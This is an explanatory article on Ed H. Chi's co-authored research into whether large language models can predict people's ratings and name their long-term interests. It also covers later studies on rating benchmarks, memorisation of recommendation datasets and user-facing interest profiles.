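# Ed H. Chi on large language models for understanding user preferences and interest journeys

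## Ed Chi's work and how recommender systems learn preferences

Ed H. Chi is a computer scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence division. He has worked on recommender systems, which choose items such as videos or books to show a person, and on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text and can follow written instructions. In May 2023 he co-authored two papers on whether LLMs can work out what people like and want. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) had LLMs predict the score a person would give a film or a book, and compared the LLMs with conventional recommenders. In *Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys*, Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues (2023) sorted people's activity histories into groups of related items and had an LLM name the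 lasting interest behind each group.

Chi was studying what people want from computers long before LLMs existed. After a doctorate at the University of Minnesota, he joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1999. According to a career history on his website, he led the Information Scent project there, which studied how people surf the web. One of his patents from those years covers a method for inferring a user's "information need" in a collection of linked documents. He moved to Google in February 2011, worked on friend and content suggestions for its social network Google+, and from 2015 led a team whose recommenders went into YouTube and the Google Play store. Google Research counts more than 420 product improvements by his team since 2013 in an older staff profile, *Ed H. Chi*, while Chi (2025) puts the number above 1,000 in the biography on his home page. He also writes there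 that he oversaw modelling for LaMDA, a family of dialogue models, and helped launch the chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, in 2023. LaMDA is also the model Christakopoulou and colleagues mostly used. More recently, his team demonstrated Astra, a "universal assistant", or one AI system that helps a person across many tasks and kinds of media.

Chi gives his title on that page as vice president of research at Google DeepMind. The page carries a 2025 copyright line, and Google has reorganised the division since. On 5 August 2026, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), Hassabis became chairman, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left to start a company with three other well-known Google researchers. Nolan adds that Noam Shazeer had already left for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic. Chi is not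 among these people, so it is likely, but not certain, that he still holds the title.

It is hard to tell how much of the two papers is Chi's own thinking. He is sixth of seven authors on the rating study and twelfth of thirteen on the journeys study. The only note on contributions in the rating study is that its first two authors, Kang and Ni, contributed equally. Computer scientists often list senior colleagues who supervised a project near the end, and Chi was leading a research group of about 120 people at the time, so he plausibly had a supervising role, though this is a guess. Chi and his coauthors share responsibility for both papers' findings and arguments. Evidence of what he personally thinks has to come from his talks and his own pages.

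### How a recommender infers taste

Collaborative filtering means predicting what one person will like from the recorded behaviour of many people. It rests on a bet that people who agreed in the past will go on agreeing, and it needs no description of the items at all. Suppose three people have rated some of four films from 1 to 5:

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | not seen | 1 |
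| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chloe | 5 | not seen | 2 | not seen |

A recommender system can predict whether Chloe would like Film D by comparing her ratings with other viewers', without knowing the film's genre. Chloe agrees with Ana about Film A and disagrees with Ben about the two films they have both seen. Ana disliked Film D and Ben loved it, so both comparisons suggest that Chloe would give it a low rating.

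Comparing people directly gets difficult when the table is large and mostly empty, because two people may not have rated any of the same films. In the film ratings that Kang and colleagues used for training, about 4 cells in 100 hold a rating. In their book ratings, which cover 1.85 million people and almost half a million books, only about one cell in 51,000 does.

Matrix factorisation is a common way round the problem. It gives every person *u* a short list of numbers, p(u), and every item *i* a list of the same length, q(i). In a simple version the predicted rating is

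predicted rating = baseline + p(u) · q(i)

where the dot means "multiply the matching numbers and add up the results". Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the squared gaps between predicted and known ratings, added up over the filled cells, are as small as possible. (In practice engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the numbers small, so that the method doesn't simply memorise a handful of ratings.)

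A baseline of 3 and one number for each person and film are enough to describe the table above. Ana gets 1, Ben −1 and Chloe 1, and Films A to D get 2, 1, −1 and −2. These values reproduce all nine known ratings exactly and also predict the missing ones. Chloe's predicted rating is 3 + 1 × (−2) = 1 for Film D and 3 + 1 × 1 = 4 for Film B. Ana never saw Film C, but her predicted rating is 2, based entirely on Ben's and Chloe's ratings of the film.

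The same technique works without ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues describe a version that factorises a table of how often people went straight from one item to another. Items that people tend to watch one after the other get similar lists of numbers.

### Why the numbers are hard to read, and what an LLM might add

Nothing in this calculation attaches a word to Chloe's 1. If we halve everyone's number and flip its sign, so that Chloe gets −0.5, and then double each film's number and flip its sign, every prediction stays the same. Chloe's number therefore means something only in combination with the films' numbers. An analyst could still look at the films at each end of the scale and guess what separates them. This is much harder with a hundred numbers per person, because rotating all the lists together blends each number with the others but leaves every prediction unchanged, so there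 may be no single number that stands for "likes comedies".

Newer recommenders use neural networks in place of the simple multiplication. In 2017, Chi's team put a recurrent network, which processes a person's history in order, behind YouTube's home page. Such networks still represent each person as lists of numbers. Christakopoulou and colleagues call these representations "hard to examine or interpret" and contrast them with how people describe their own interests, such as having just taken up the ukulele or wanting to plant a vertical garden. They are concerned partly with control, because a person can ask for more or less of an interest after reading the system's description of it, but can't do so from a list of numbers.

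An LLM might help here because it can write the description in plain language. But the LLM is a separate model working from the same history, so its description doesn't explain the recommender's own numbers and could disagree with them.

An LLM might also bring knowledge about the items. Collaborative filtering has no ratings to work from when a film is new, which is known as the cold-start problem. An LLM may have learned a good deal about a film or its director from its training text, so the title alone can be informative. Kang and colleagues start from the observation that collaborative filtering depends on large volumes of ratings, while LLMs typically need far less data for a new task and already have broad knowledge of films and products. The model still needs information about Chloe herself, though. In both studies, that information comes from the person's recorded history, which the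 researchers write out as text and give to the model.

### Four ways to adapt an LLM

Researchers can adapt a general-purpose LLM to a task like this in several ways, which differ in how many examples they need and how much of the model they change. The prompt is the text a person gives the model, and the parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

| Method | What it adds | What training changes | Examples needed |
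|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | An instruction | Nothing | None |
| Few-shot prompting | An instruction and a few worked examples | Nothing | A handful |
| Prompt tuning | A short numerical prefix | Only the prefix | Tens to hundreds |
| Fine-tuning | Nothing to the prompt | All the parameters | Thousands |

In rating prediction, a zero-shot prompt lists films a person has already rated, with their genres and scores, and names a new film whose score the model must predict. The person's past ratings are part of the question and don't count as worked examples. A worked example includes a viewer's history, a new film, and the score that viewer later gave it. Kang and colleagues put three of these in their few-shot prompts, and Christakopoulou and colleagues used five to ten for their task of naming interests.

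Prompt tuning is the least intuitive of the four. Before an LLM processes a prompt, it converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers. Prompt tuning puts a few extra lists, called a prefix, in front of these. The extra lists don't correspond to actual words, and training adjusts only them until the model's answers come close to those in the examples. Christakopoulou and colleagues used a prefix of only five lists with a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA. The method is useful because one copy of the model can serve many tasks, each with its own prefix.

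Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. Christakopoulou and colleagues note that it typically gives the best results on data similar to the training data, but requires the most computing and maintenance. They fine-tuned on twenty thousand playlists that users had created and named. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two much smaller Flan-T5 models, with 250 million and 11 billion parameters, on people's ratings. They didn't try prompt tuning, and list it as future work.

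### How to score a prediction

Rating prediction means using a person's past ratings to estimate the score, here 1 to 5, that they will give an item. Kang and colleagues judge the estimates by three measures.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction. Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count more. A lower value is better for both.

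AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well predictions rank items that a person liked above items that they didn't. Kang and colleagues count an item as liked if its true rating is 4 or more. AUC is the share of all pairs of one liked and one not-liked item in which the liked item got the higher prediction, with ties usually counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

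Take three films with these ratings:

| | True rating | Predicted rating | Error | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 4 | 4 | 0 | Yes |
| Second film | 2 | 3 | +1 | No |
| Third film | 5 | 3 | −2 | Yes |

MAE = (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.0

RMSE = √((0² + 1² + 2²) / 3) = √(5/3) ≈ 1.29

AUC compares two pairs of films, because the second film is the only negative. The first film's prediction is higher than the second's (4 versus 3), so that pair scores 1. The third film's prediction ties with the second's at 3, so that pair scores 0.5. The AUC is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.

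How ties are counted matters because a model that answers in whole stars will produce many of them. Kang and colleagues report an AUC of exactly 0.5 for a method that always predicts the same average rating, which is what counting each tie as half would give.

MAE and RMSE can disagree about which of two methods is better. Suppose someone's true ratings are 5, 5, 5 and 1. Predicting 5 every time gives an MAE of 1.0 and an RMSE of 2.0. Predicting the average, 4, every time gives a worse MAE of 1.5 but a better RMSE of about 1.73. MAE favours a method that is usually exact but occasionally very wrong, while RMSE favours one that accepts more small errors to avoid large ones.

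AUC doesn't measure the size of the errors. Adding one star to each prediction in the three-film example raises RMSE to about 1.41 but leaves AUC at 0.75. This suits a recommender, which mostly needs to put the right items at the top of a list. But the two ratings in a pair need not come from the same person. Kang and colleagues scored each method on a random sample of 2,000 test ratings per dataset, and with 1.85 million people in the book data, nearly all the pairs there must compare ratings from different readers. A method can therefore do well by predicting higher ratings for generous raters, without putting any single reader's books in the right order. Predicting each reader's past average rating, regardless of the book, gave an AUC of 0.80.

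## Benchmark tests: can a language model predict a person's ratings?

Kang and colleagues found that LLMs working from a prompt alone predicted ratings worse than a well-tuned recommender, while LLMs fine-tuned on ratings did about as well as one. The models date from 2022 and early 2023, so their scores are out of date. But the study also found that a person's own average rating is surprisingly hard for an LLM to beat, and this was often still true in tests from 2025 and 2026.

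### How the test worked

The film data, MovieLens-1M, holds about a million ratings by 6,040 people. The book data, Amazon-Books, comes from Amazon reviews and leaves out people and books with fewer than five ratings. Kang and colleagues sorted all the ratings by time, trained on the first 90% and tested on the rest, so no method could learn from ratings made after the ones it had to predict. They limited the test sample to 2,000 ratings per dataset because large LLMs were expensive to run, and cut each person's history to the ten most recent ratings.

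The zero-shot prompt for films opened with the task and the 1-to-5 scale. A typical entry in the person's rating history was *Babe* (1995), a children's comedy drama, with a score of 4, and the model might have to predict their rating for *The Player* (1992). Some models answered with an explanation instead of a number, so the researchers added instructions like "Do not give reasoning". The prompt gave no information about what other people thought of the film.

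The researchers tested three models without training them on ratings: OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (175 billion parameters), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and Google's Flan-U-PaLM (540 billion). They also fine-tuned two much smaller models, Flan-T5-Base and Flan-T5-XXL, and tried two ways of adapting these text generators to predict ratings.

Classification treats the five ratings as separate categories. The model gives each one a probability and predicts the most probable. Regression replaces the model's last layer, which normally scores every entry in its vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number. Training then reduces the squared difference between that number and the true rating.

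The choice between classification and regression matters when the model is unsure. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of rating a book 5 and a 40% chance of rating it 3. Classification predicts 5, while regression tends to predict a value near the average, 4.2. Predicting 5 gives a lower expected MAE than predicting 4.2 (0.80 against 0.96) but a higher RMSE (1.26 against 0.98).

The researchers compared the LLMs with baselines that included three simple averages and matrix factorisation, which used only the record of who rated what. The strongest baseline was Transformer+MLP, a neural network they built to use the same titles, genres and past scores as the LLMs. They ran more than 100 trials to find good settings for the trained recommenders. This makes the comparison more convincing, because a new method can easily look good against a badly tuned old one.

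### What the scores show

These are the main results. Lower is better for RMSE and MAE, and higher is better for AUC.

| Method | RMSE, films | RMSE, books | MAE, films | MAE, books | AUC, films | AUC, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-U-PaLM, zero-shot | 1.0677 | 0.9565 | 0.7740 | 0.5569 | 0.7084 | 0.7676 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 1.0081 | 1.0081 | 0.8193 | 0.8093 | 0.6794 | 0.6778 |
| text-davinci-003, zero-shot | 1.0460 | 0.8890 | 0.7850 | 0.5442 | 0.6951 | 0.7416 |
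| Average of all ratings | 1.1564 | 0.9482 | 0.9758 | 0.7609 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Item's average | 0.9749 | 0.9342 | 0.7778 | 0.7078 | 0.7395 | 0.6041 |
| Person's past average | 1.0196 | 0.8527 | 0.7959 | 0.5502 | 0.7266 | 0.8047 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.9552 | 1.7960 | 0.7436 | 1.1070 | 0.7734 | 0.7638 |
| Transformer+MLP | 0.8848 | 0.8143 | 0.7036 | 0.5541 | 0.7979 | 0.8042 |
| Flan-T5-Base, classification | 1.0110 | 0.9856 | 0.6805 | 0.4685 | 0.7590 | 0.6292 |
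| Flan-T5-Base, regression | 0.9187 | 0.8413 | 0.7092 | 0.5317 | 0.7949 | 0.8182 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, regression | 0.8979 | 0.8301 | 0.6986 | 0.5122 | 0.8042 | 0.8312 |

On films, ChatGPT had the best zero-shot RMSE, 1.0081. Predicting each film's average rating did better, at 0.9749, and Transformer+MLP did better still, at 0.8848. The comparison with the average was a little unfair, because a film's average draws on other people's ratings and the LLMs had none. Kang and colleagues point out that the same film can have different averages on different platforms, so a model can't predict the right one without the data.

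That explanation doesn't work for books. Predicting each person's past average rating gave an RMSE of 0.8527, better than all three zero-shot LLMs, even though the LLMs had up to ten of that person's ratings in the prompt. The training data contains only nine or ten ratings per person on average, so for many people the prompt probably included their whole rating history. The LLMs could have come close to the past-average score by averaging the ratings in the prompt.

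Dai, Zhou and Joachims (2024), in *Language-Based User Profiles for Recommendation*, found a similar weakness in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Without fine-tuning, it was competitive with matrix factorisation only when data was scarce. Matrix factorisation improved greatly as they added other people's ratings, which the LLM could not use. They also attributed Llama 2's error partly to its tendency to answer in whole numbers.

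Fine-tuning closed most of the gap. In both datasets, the fine-tuned Flan-T5-XXL did better than Transformer+MLP on MAE and AUC but worse on RMSE. Kang and colleagues describe fine-tuned LLMs as "comparable or even better", which is fair if "better" refers to MAE and AUC. But RMSE is the measure closest to what both models were trained to minimise, which was squared error.

### Checking the conclusions against the figures

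Some of the paper's other statements fit its results less well. It reports no clear pattern in RMSE or MAE from few-shot prompting, but adding three worked examples made RMSE worse in all six comparisons (three models on two datasets). The increase ranged from 0.004, for Flan-U-PaLM on films, to 0.18, for text-davinci-003 on books. The paper also says that AUC improved, which is true in five cases, but Flan-U-PaLM's AUC on books fell from 0.7676 to 0.7439. *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also found that worked examples didn't reliably help, and suggests this may be because the examples describe people with different rating habits from the person in question.

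Classification did much worse than regression on RMSE and AUC, but it had the lowest MAE of any method on both datasets. The example of the reader torn between 5 and 3 shows how this can happen. The paper also states, incorrectly, that classification did much worse than regression on all three measures.

ChatGPT's zero-shot RMSE is 1.0081 for both films and books, although its other scores differ between the two. A match to four decimal places is unlikely, so one of the figures may be a copying error. If the film figure is wrong, the best reliable zero-shot RMSE for films is text-davinci-003's 1.0460.

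The claim that LLMs need less data has better support, at least for books. Fine-tuning ran for 50,000 steps of 64 examples, or 3.2 million examples. This is about 18% of the book training set, so the fine-tuned models reached their scores without training on most of the ratings. For films, 3.2 million examples is 3.6 passes through the whole training set, so the final film scores aren't evidence that LLMs need less data.

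The other evidence comes from curves that track AUC during training. The LLM did well after seeing a small fraction of the data, whereas Transformer+MLP needed at least one full pass through it. Needing fewer ratings doesn't mean the LLM needs less computation, because each training step updates up to 11 billion parameters and the model had already learned from a vast amount of text.

### Small samples, different models and memorised data

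With 2,000 test ratings, small differences may be due to chance. By a standard approximation, an AUC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01 at this sample size, and Flan-T5-XXL's lead over Transformer+MLP on films is only 0.006. Both methods were tested on the same ratings, which makes the difference between them more reliable than either score alone, but the paper gives no error bars. The lead of 0.027 on books is more likely to be real.

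The effect of size is also hard to separate from other differences between models. Kang and colleagues conclude that only LLMs with more than 100 billion parameters do reasonably well without training on ratings. But their large models came from different families than most of the small ones and were trained differently. Text-davinci-003, with about a third as many parameters as Flan-U-PaLM, had a lower RMSE on both datasets. Comparing the two fine-tuned Flan-T5 regression models isolates size better. XXL has 44 times as many parameters as Base, and its RMSE was 0.02 lower on films and 0.01 lower on books.

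The LLMs may also have already seen the answers, since MovieLens-1M is a public dataset. A model that had memorised it could recall ratings instead of predicting them. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, gave models the ID number of each film in the dataset and asked for its title. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model family behind the 2023 ChatGPT scores, got 60% right. It also reproduced 17% of the records describing users, and named the next film in a person's history 8 to 9% of the time. The newer GPT-4o recovered 81% of the titles.

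None of this shows that the models had memorised ratings. In the history test, the models had to name the next film, not the person's rating of it, and knowing a title from its ID number doesn't help when the prompt already contains the title. Estimates of how much viewing history the models memorised also vary widely. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a test in which three open models were given all but the last item in a person's MovieLens history. They named the missing item in at most 0.22% of cases, and showed no measurable memorisation of book data. In *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) recovered under 0.1% of user records and ratings from a small Llama model. Di Palma and colleagues had reported 11% and 6% for the same model, so the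 estimate seems to depend heavily on how researchers prompt the model and count its successes.

Memorisation would have helped the LLMs, so it can't explain why the zero-shot models did worse than using a film's average rating. Memorisation is a more serious problem for studies in which LLMs do well. When Di Palma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recommend films, its first suggestion was in the hidden part of the person's history 28% of the time, compared with 4% for the best conventional method. Models that had memorised more also tended to recommend better. But larger models may be better at both memorising and recommending, so this correlation doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's advantage came from memorisation.

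### Does a good prediction show understanding?

A rating mixes several things together:

rating = overall average + person's generosity + item's general appeal + personal match + noise

Most people would say that understanding someone's preferences means knowing the personal match, which also makes one person's recommendations different from another's. Adjusting for how generously a person rates can lower the error, but it doesn't change the order of that person's list. Otero and Parapar (2026) explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that researchers moved from rating errors to ranking measures largely because people see a list of items without the predicted scores.

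Kang and colleagues compared the LLMs with two simple baselines, one that predicts the person's average rating and one that predicts the item's average rating. They didn't test a simple baseline that combines the two, so it is unclear how much of the fine-tuned models' success came from predicting how well an item suits a particular person.

Tan and colleagues tried to separate personal preference from people's rating habits and an item's general quality. They first showed that simple averages predict ratings of Amazon products about as well as LLM methods, including the 2023 study's prompts, as measured by MAE and RMSE. They then built a test called PerRecBench from small groups of people who had bought the same item at around the same time. The LLM had to rank the people in each group by how much they liked the item relative to their usual rating. For example, a 4-star rating is below average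 for a buyer who averages 4.8 stars but well above average for one who averages 3.0. Because everyone in a group rated the same item, its general quality couldn't help the model rank them.

The 19 LLMs did poorly. Their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.18 on Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings where 1 is perfect and 0 is what guessing would give. The top score, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corresponds to ordering about 59 of every 100 pairs correctly. A model's RMSE and MAE were also poor predictors of its score on this test. Fine-tuning helped somewhat. The best of several methods raised a small Llama model's score from 0.04 to 0.13. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the result is a good reason not to treat a low rating error as proof of understanding.

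Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, approached the same problem by shuffling each person's past scores among the items they had rated. This preserves the person's average but scrambles the information about which items they liked. On MovieLens, shuffling raised the MAE of two small open models by only 0.02 and 0.03, and these increases could be due to chance. Even with the correct history, the models' MAEs were 0.937 and 0.921, worse than the 0.817 from always predicting the person's median past rating.

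LLMs can take account of what people like. In a second test, on ratings of coats, shuffling raised their errors by 0.14 and 0.21, so they did use the link between items and scores. Shuffling barely affected them in the film test, but it barely affected a simple statistical model either, which suggests that the films' genres held little useful information. Gupta gave the models only the genres, without titles, so they couldn't use anything they knew about particular films.

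### Newer models and written reviews

It is hard to tell from ten scores why someone liked a film. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested whether people's reviews would help models predict their ratings. They gave eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, five items that a person had rated, first with the scores alone and then with the reviews as well. Across films, books and recipes, adding reviews improved the ranking of predictions in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered prediction error (RMSE) in 21.

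The gain was largest for o3 on films. Its RMSE fell from 2.351 to 2.046, and its rank correlation (from −1 to 1, where 1 means a perfect order) rose from 0.341 to 0.488. The films were scored from 1 to 10, so the errors aren't comparable with the 2023 ones. Matrix factorisation had a slightly worse RMSE, 2.086, but a better rank correlation, 0.557. As a check, the researchers paired the person's own scores with other people's reviews and gave them to two smaller models. Performance dropped, so the models were evidently using the content of the reviews.

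Even with reviews, no model beat the person's own average on RMSE for books or recipes. On books, the average scored 1.126, and the best LLM result was 1.149, from o3 when it first wrote the review it expected the person to write. Most ratings in both datasets are at or near the maximum, so a method that always guesses high does well. Ryu and Yanaka acknowledge that some of the models may have seen the data in training.

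The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better. OpenAI's o3 dates from April 2025, and Gupta's two models had only 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. *MemoryCD* (2026), a benchmark that uses real people's histories from 12 domains, includes more elaborate systems for storing and using those histories, but concludes that these systems are still far from satisfying users.

Summarising a person's tastes in words can lose information that helps to predict ratings. When Ryu and Yanaka had models turn the reviews into a short description of the person's tastes, predictions from the description alone were clearly worse than predictions from the reviews and scores. In Gupta's coat test, replacing the full history with LLM-written notes raised MAE by 0.08 for one model and 0.15 for the other. But the loss depends on the task. Dai and colleagues found that profiles of 50 to 200 words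 worked about as well as the full history for predicting which of two films a person would prefer, while long histories were better than profiles for predicting exact ratings.

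## Surveys and activity logs: finding and naming interest journeys

The rating tests measure predictions of how much someone will like one item. Christakopoulou and colleagues looked instead for lasting interests, needs and goals, such as learning the ukulele, which they call interest journeys. Their system sorts a history into journeys (journey extraction) and names them (journey naming). Both steps beat the alternatives in the team's tests, but the team didn't ask people whether the names fitted. Chi and some of the same colleagues did ask in a 2026 study, and most people thought the names fitted.

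### What people told the researchers

The team sent online surveys to about 12,000 US users of an unnamed platform. About 66% of respondents had recently used it for a journey they valued. Of these, about 8 in 10 had followed a journey for more than a month, and half said some journeys last over a year. Most had one to three journeys going at once, but 3 in 10 had four or more. In a separate survey, entertainment (50%) and learning new skills (34%) were among the most valued kinds.

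Half of respondents said the search bar was the feature they used most for their journeys, compared with 20% for the recommendation feed. Christakopoulou and colleagues take this as a sign that recommenders serve lasting interests poorly, but people may prefer to search when they already know what they want. The 66% figure is also rough because the researchers don't report how many people replied, and people with a hobby may have been more likely to answer.

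The team then interviewed nine respondents in person. One first described their interest as "gardening" and later as "designing hydroponic systems for small spaces". "Greenhouse designs for cold climates" was irrelevant to someone who gardens indoors, although both topics belong under gardening. A fixed list of topics would miss distinctions like this, so the researchers decided to group each person's items separately.

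### Sorting a history into journeys

The system describes each item by its salient terms, which are single words or two-word phrases with weights between 0 and 1. The terms come from sources such as the item's title, its description and the searches that led people to click on it. A model trained on human judgements of relevance sets the weights, and very common terms count for less.

The algorithm then goes through a person's history one item at a time:

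1. It compares the item's terms with those of each journey found so far, using cosine similarity.
2. If the best match scores at least 0.1, the item joins that journey, and the algorithm adds the item's terms to the journey's.
3. If no journey scores that high, the item starts a new one.
4. At the end, the algorithm drops journeys that contain only one item.

Cosine similarity is 0 when two lists share no terms, and 1 when they have the same terms in the same proportions:

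similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot works as it does in matrix factorisation, with a term missing from one list counting as 0. The symbol |a| means the square root of the sum of a's squared weights.

Suppose someone watches a video with the terms {ukulele 0.9, chords 0.4} and then one with {ukulele 0.8, strumming 0.5}. The videos share only "ukulele", so their similarity is 0.72 / (√0.97 × √0.89) ≈ 0.77, and the second video joins the first one's journey. A hydroponics video with none of these terms scores 0 and starts a new journey.

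A threshold of 0.1 is quite permissive. Adding up the terms of the two ukulele videos gives the journey {ukulele 1.7, chords 0.4, strumming 0.5}. A guitar video with {guitar 0.8, chords 0.5} shares only "chords" with it, but the similarity is about 0.12, so the video joins the journey. A higher threshold gives narrower journeys. In one real example, a threshold of 0.05 produced a single public transport journey, while 0.1 split it into public transport in general, public transport in London, and video games that simulate public transport. The researchers chose 0.1 because the resulting journeys looked most coherent to them.

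### How well the sorting worked

Nobody had a large set of histories that people had sorted into journeys themselves, so the team used playlists on learning topics instead. They mixed two randomly chosen playlists and checked whether the algorithm could separate them again. Its recall, the share of a playlist's items that it recovered, was 0.82. Two methods that divide the whole catalogue into the same groups for everyone did much worse. Recall was 0.29 for the method that groups items people tend to view one after the other, and 0.16 for the one that groups items that look and sound alike.

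Recall alone is a weak test, because a method that puts every item in one group gets a perfect score. Precision, the share of items placed in the right group, would reveal this. Christakopoulou and colleagues define precision but don't include it in their results table. The algorithm produced more groups than there were playlists, so it didn't put everything in one group, but it could still have made some large, mixed groups alongside many small ones.

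The test was also easier than sorting a real history, because two random playlists usually have little in common, whereas one person's interests may overlap. The playlists covered only learning, although respondents valued entertainment more. On 300 real histories, the algorithm left about 40% of items alone, compared with 79% and 90% for the other two methods, and the system would ignore those items.

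### Naming the journeys

To name a journey, the system gives an LLM the titles of the journey's items and has it complete the sentence "I would describe one of my interests as:". The names the LLM produced for real users include "the art of photography" and "go kart racing".

The 20,000 playlists the team used to fine-tune LaMDA often had short, uninformative names. For prompt tuning, they collected three sets of fewer than 100 examples each. One came from interviews with users, one from collections people had saved on another platform, and one from collections that expert editors had put together and named. The editors' examples gave the best results.

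The main measure was BLEURT, a score from a neural network that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. "Growing plants without soil" and "hydroponic gardening" share no words, but should still get credit for meaning much the same thing. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised LaMDA's BLEURT score from 31.68 to 43.28. Prompt tuning did better than worked examples on all three test sets, but its comparison with fine-tuning was mixed:

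| Test set | What the LLM's names were compared with | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 expert collections | The editors' names | Prompt tuning |
| 10,000 playlists | The users' names | Fine-tuning |
| 10,000 journeys from real histories | The titles of the items | Prompt tuning |

Christakopoulou and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning generalises better. But on the first two test sets, each method did better on the kind of data it had trained on. Only the third test set was new to both methods. It had no correct names to compare with, so the researchers scored each name against the titles the LLM had used to write it. A name that repeats words from the titles could score well even if the person would describe the interest differently. The results are still useful because they show that fewer than 100 well-written examples can work about as well as 20,000 ordinary ones.

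The researchers also tested whether LaMDA could do the sorting itself. It named journeys better when given one at a time than when given the whole history. But the reported settings limited the input to 256 tokens, or pieces of words, and a month of titles would often be longer than that, so LaMDA may have received only part of the history.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, including Chi and Christakopoulou, found in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) that newer models also benefit from sorting. They used the 2023 sorting algorithm with Google's Gemini models. The model wrote "bengali tv shows" from one person's unsorted history, but named particular series when the videos were in groups.

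Safety matters because the names are meant to appear on a user's screen. Christakopoulou and colleagues used LaMDA's scoring model to rate them. Names for real histories scored lower on safety than names for playlists or expert collections, even though the same LLM wrote them all. The researchers conclude that a name's safety depends largely on what the person has been watching. A readable profile can also reveal sensitive preferences to anyone who sees it, a risk that *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) describes.

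### An early test of recommendations

The team also checked whether journeys could improve recommendations. They compared about 100 users' journeys from one month with what the platform recommended the next day. A journey counted as served if its terms had a similarity above 0.2 with the average terms of the recommended items. The existing recommender served 10.2% of journeys. When the team searched the platform for each journey's name and used the results as recommendations, the share rose to 25.3%.

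We should expect an increase like this, because searching for "hydroponic gardening" returns hydroponics videos, which resemble the history that the name came from. The test doesn't show that anyone wanted more of these videos or would have watched them. Christakopoulou and colleagues call the analysis early and say a live trial is needed.

### Do people recognise themselves?

Wang and colleagues surveyed thousands of US users about the names. Each participant saw three videos from one group in their own history and, if they remembered watching them, rated the LLM's name for the group. Over 80% said the name summarised the videos "very closely" or "extremely closely", and 71% were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. In a second survey, 57% preferred the LLM's descriptions to topics from a conventional database, and 20% rated the two equally.

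This is much better evidence than a BLEURT score. But people were judging whether a name fitted three videos, which is easier than judging whether a whole profile describes them. When users were dissatisfied, it was mainly because the LLM had missed major interests, inferred interests from occasional viewing, listed outdated ones or repeated itself.

LLMs often seem to miss interests. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 LLMs could find interests that had enough support in a person's activity, such as two likes or three long views. On synthetic histories built from real activity, every model had higher precision than recall. For example, about 82% of the interest categories DeepSeek-R1 named had enough support, but it found only 44% of the categories that all the models combined found. This matters if users are expected to correct their profiles, because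 a wrong interest is easier to notice than a missing one.

People can also recognise themselves in a profile that does little to improve recommendations. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of the music service Deezer to rate LLM-written profiles of their taste. The employees rated their own profiles above other people's, but these ratings were only weakly related to how well the profiles predicted what they listened to. Profiles with more rap got lower ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for people's usual tastes, so some listeners may consistently get worse profiles.

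### When behaviour and wishes differ

A more basic objection is that what people do may not show what they want. Someone can spend hours on celebrity gossip and wish they hadn't. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) mathematically models a platform that tries to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. In this model, people can have long sessions they get little from, and engagement can rise steadily until they suddenly quit. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argue that behaviour shows what people choose now, while someone who wants to get fitter needs help working out what they should choose in future.

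Christakopoulou and colleagues partly accounted for this by selecting histories using "valued" interactions, which had to last a minimum time and score highly on a model that predicts users' answers to satisfaction surveys. But those predictions can also be wrong. Their main answer is that readable names would give people more control by letting them ask for less "celebrity gossip", for example, but the 2023 study doesn't test this.

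Meta has since built a similar system for Instagram and Facebook (*CLEAR*; Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026). It shows people some of the interests it has inferred and lets them add or remove entries. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% (about 5% of all those shown) reflected things they had viewed without being personally interested, and 29% reflected passing interests. But Meta filters out poorly supported interests before displaying them, and people don't always want to encourage an interest that is accurate.

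Asking people what they want has limits too. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compares the stated news interests of 698 people with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, compared with 62% when the researchers shuffled the stated interests between people. The overall overlap between stated interests and clicks was low, so stated interests reflected people's main interest much better than the full range of what they read.

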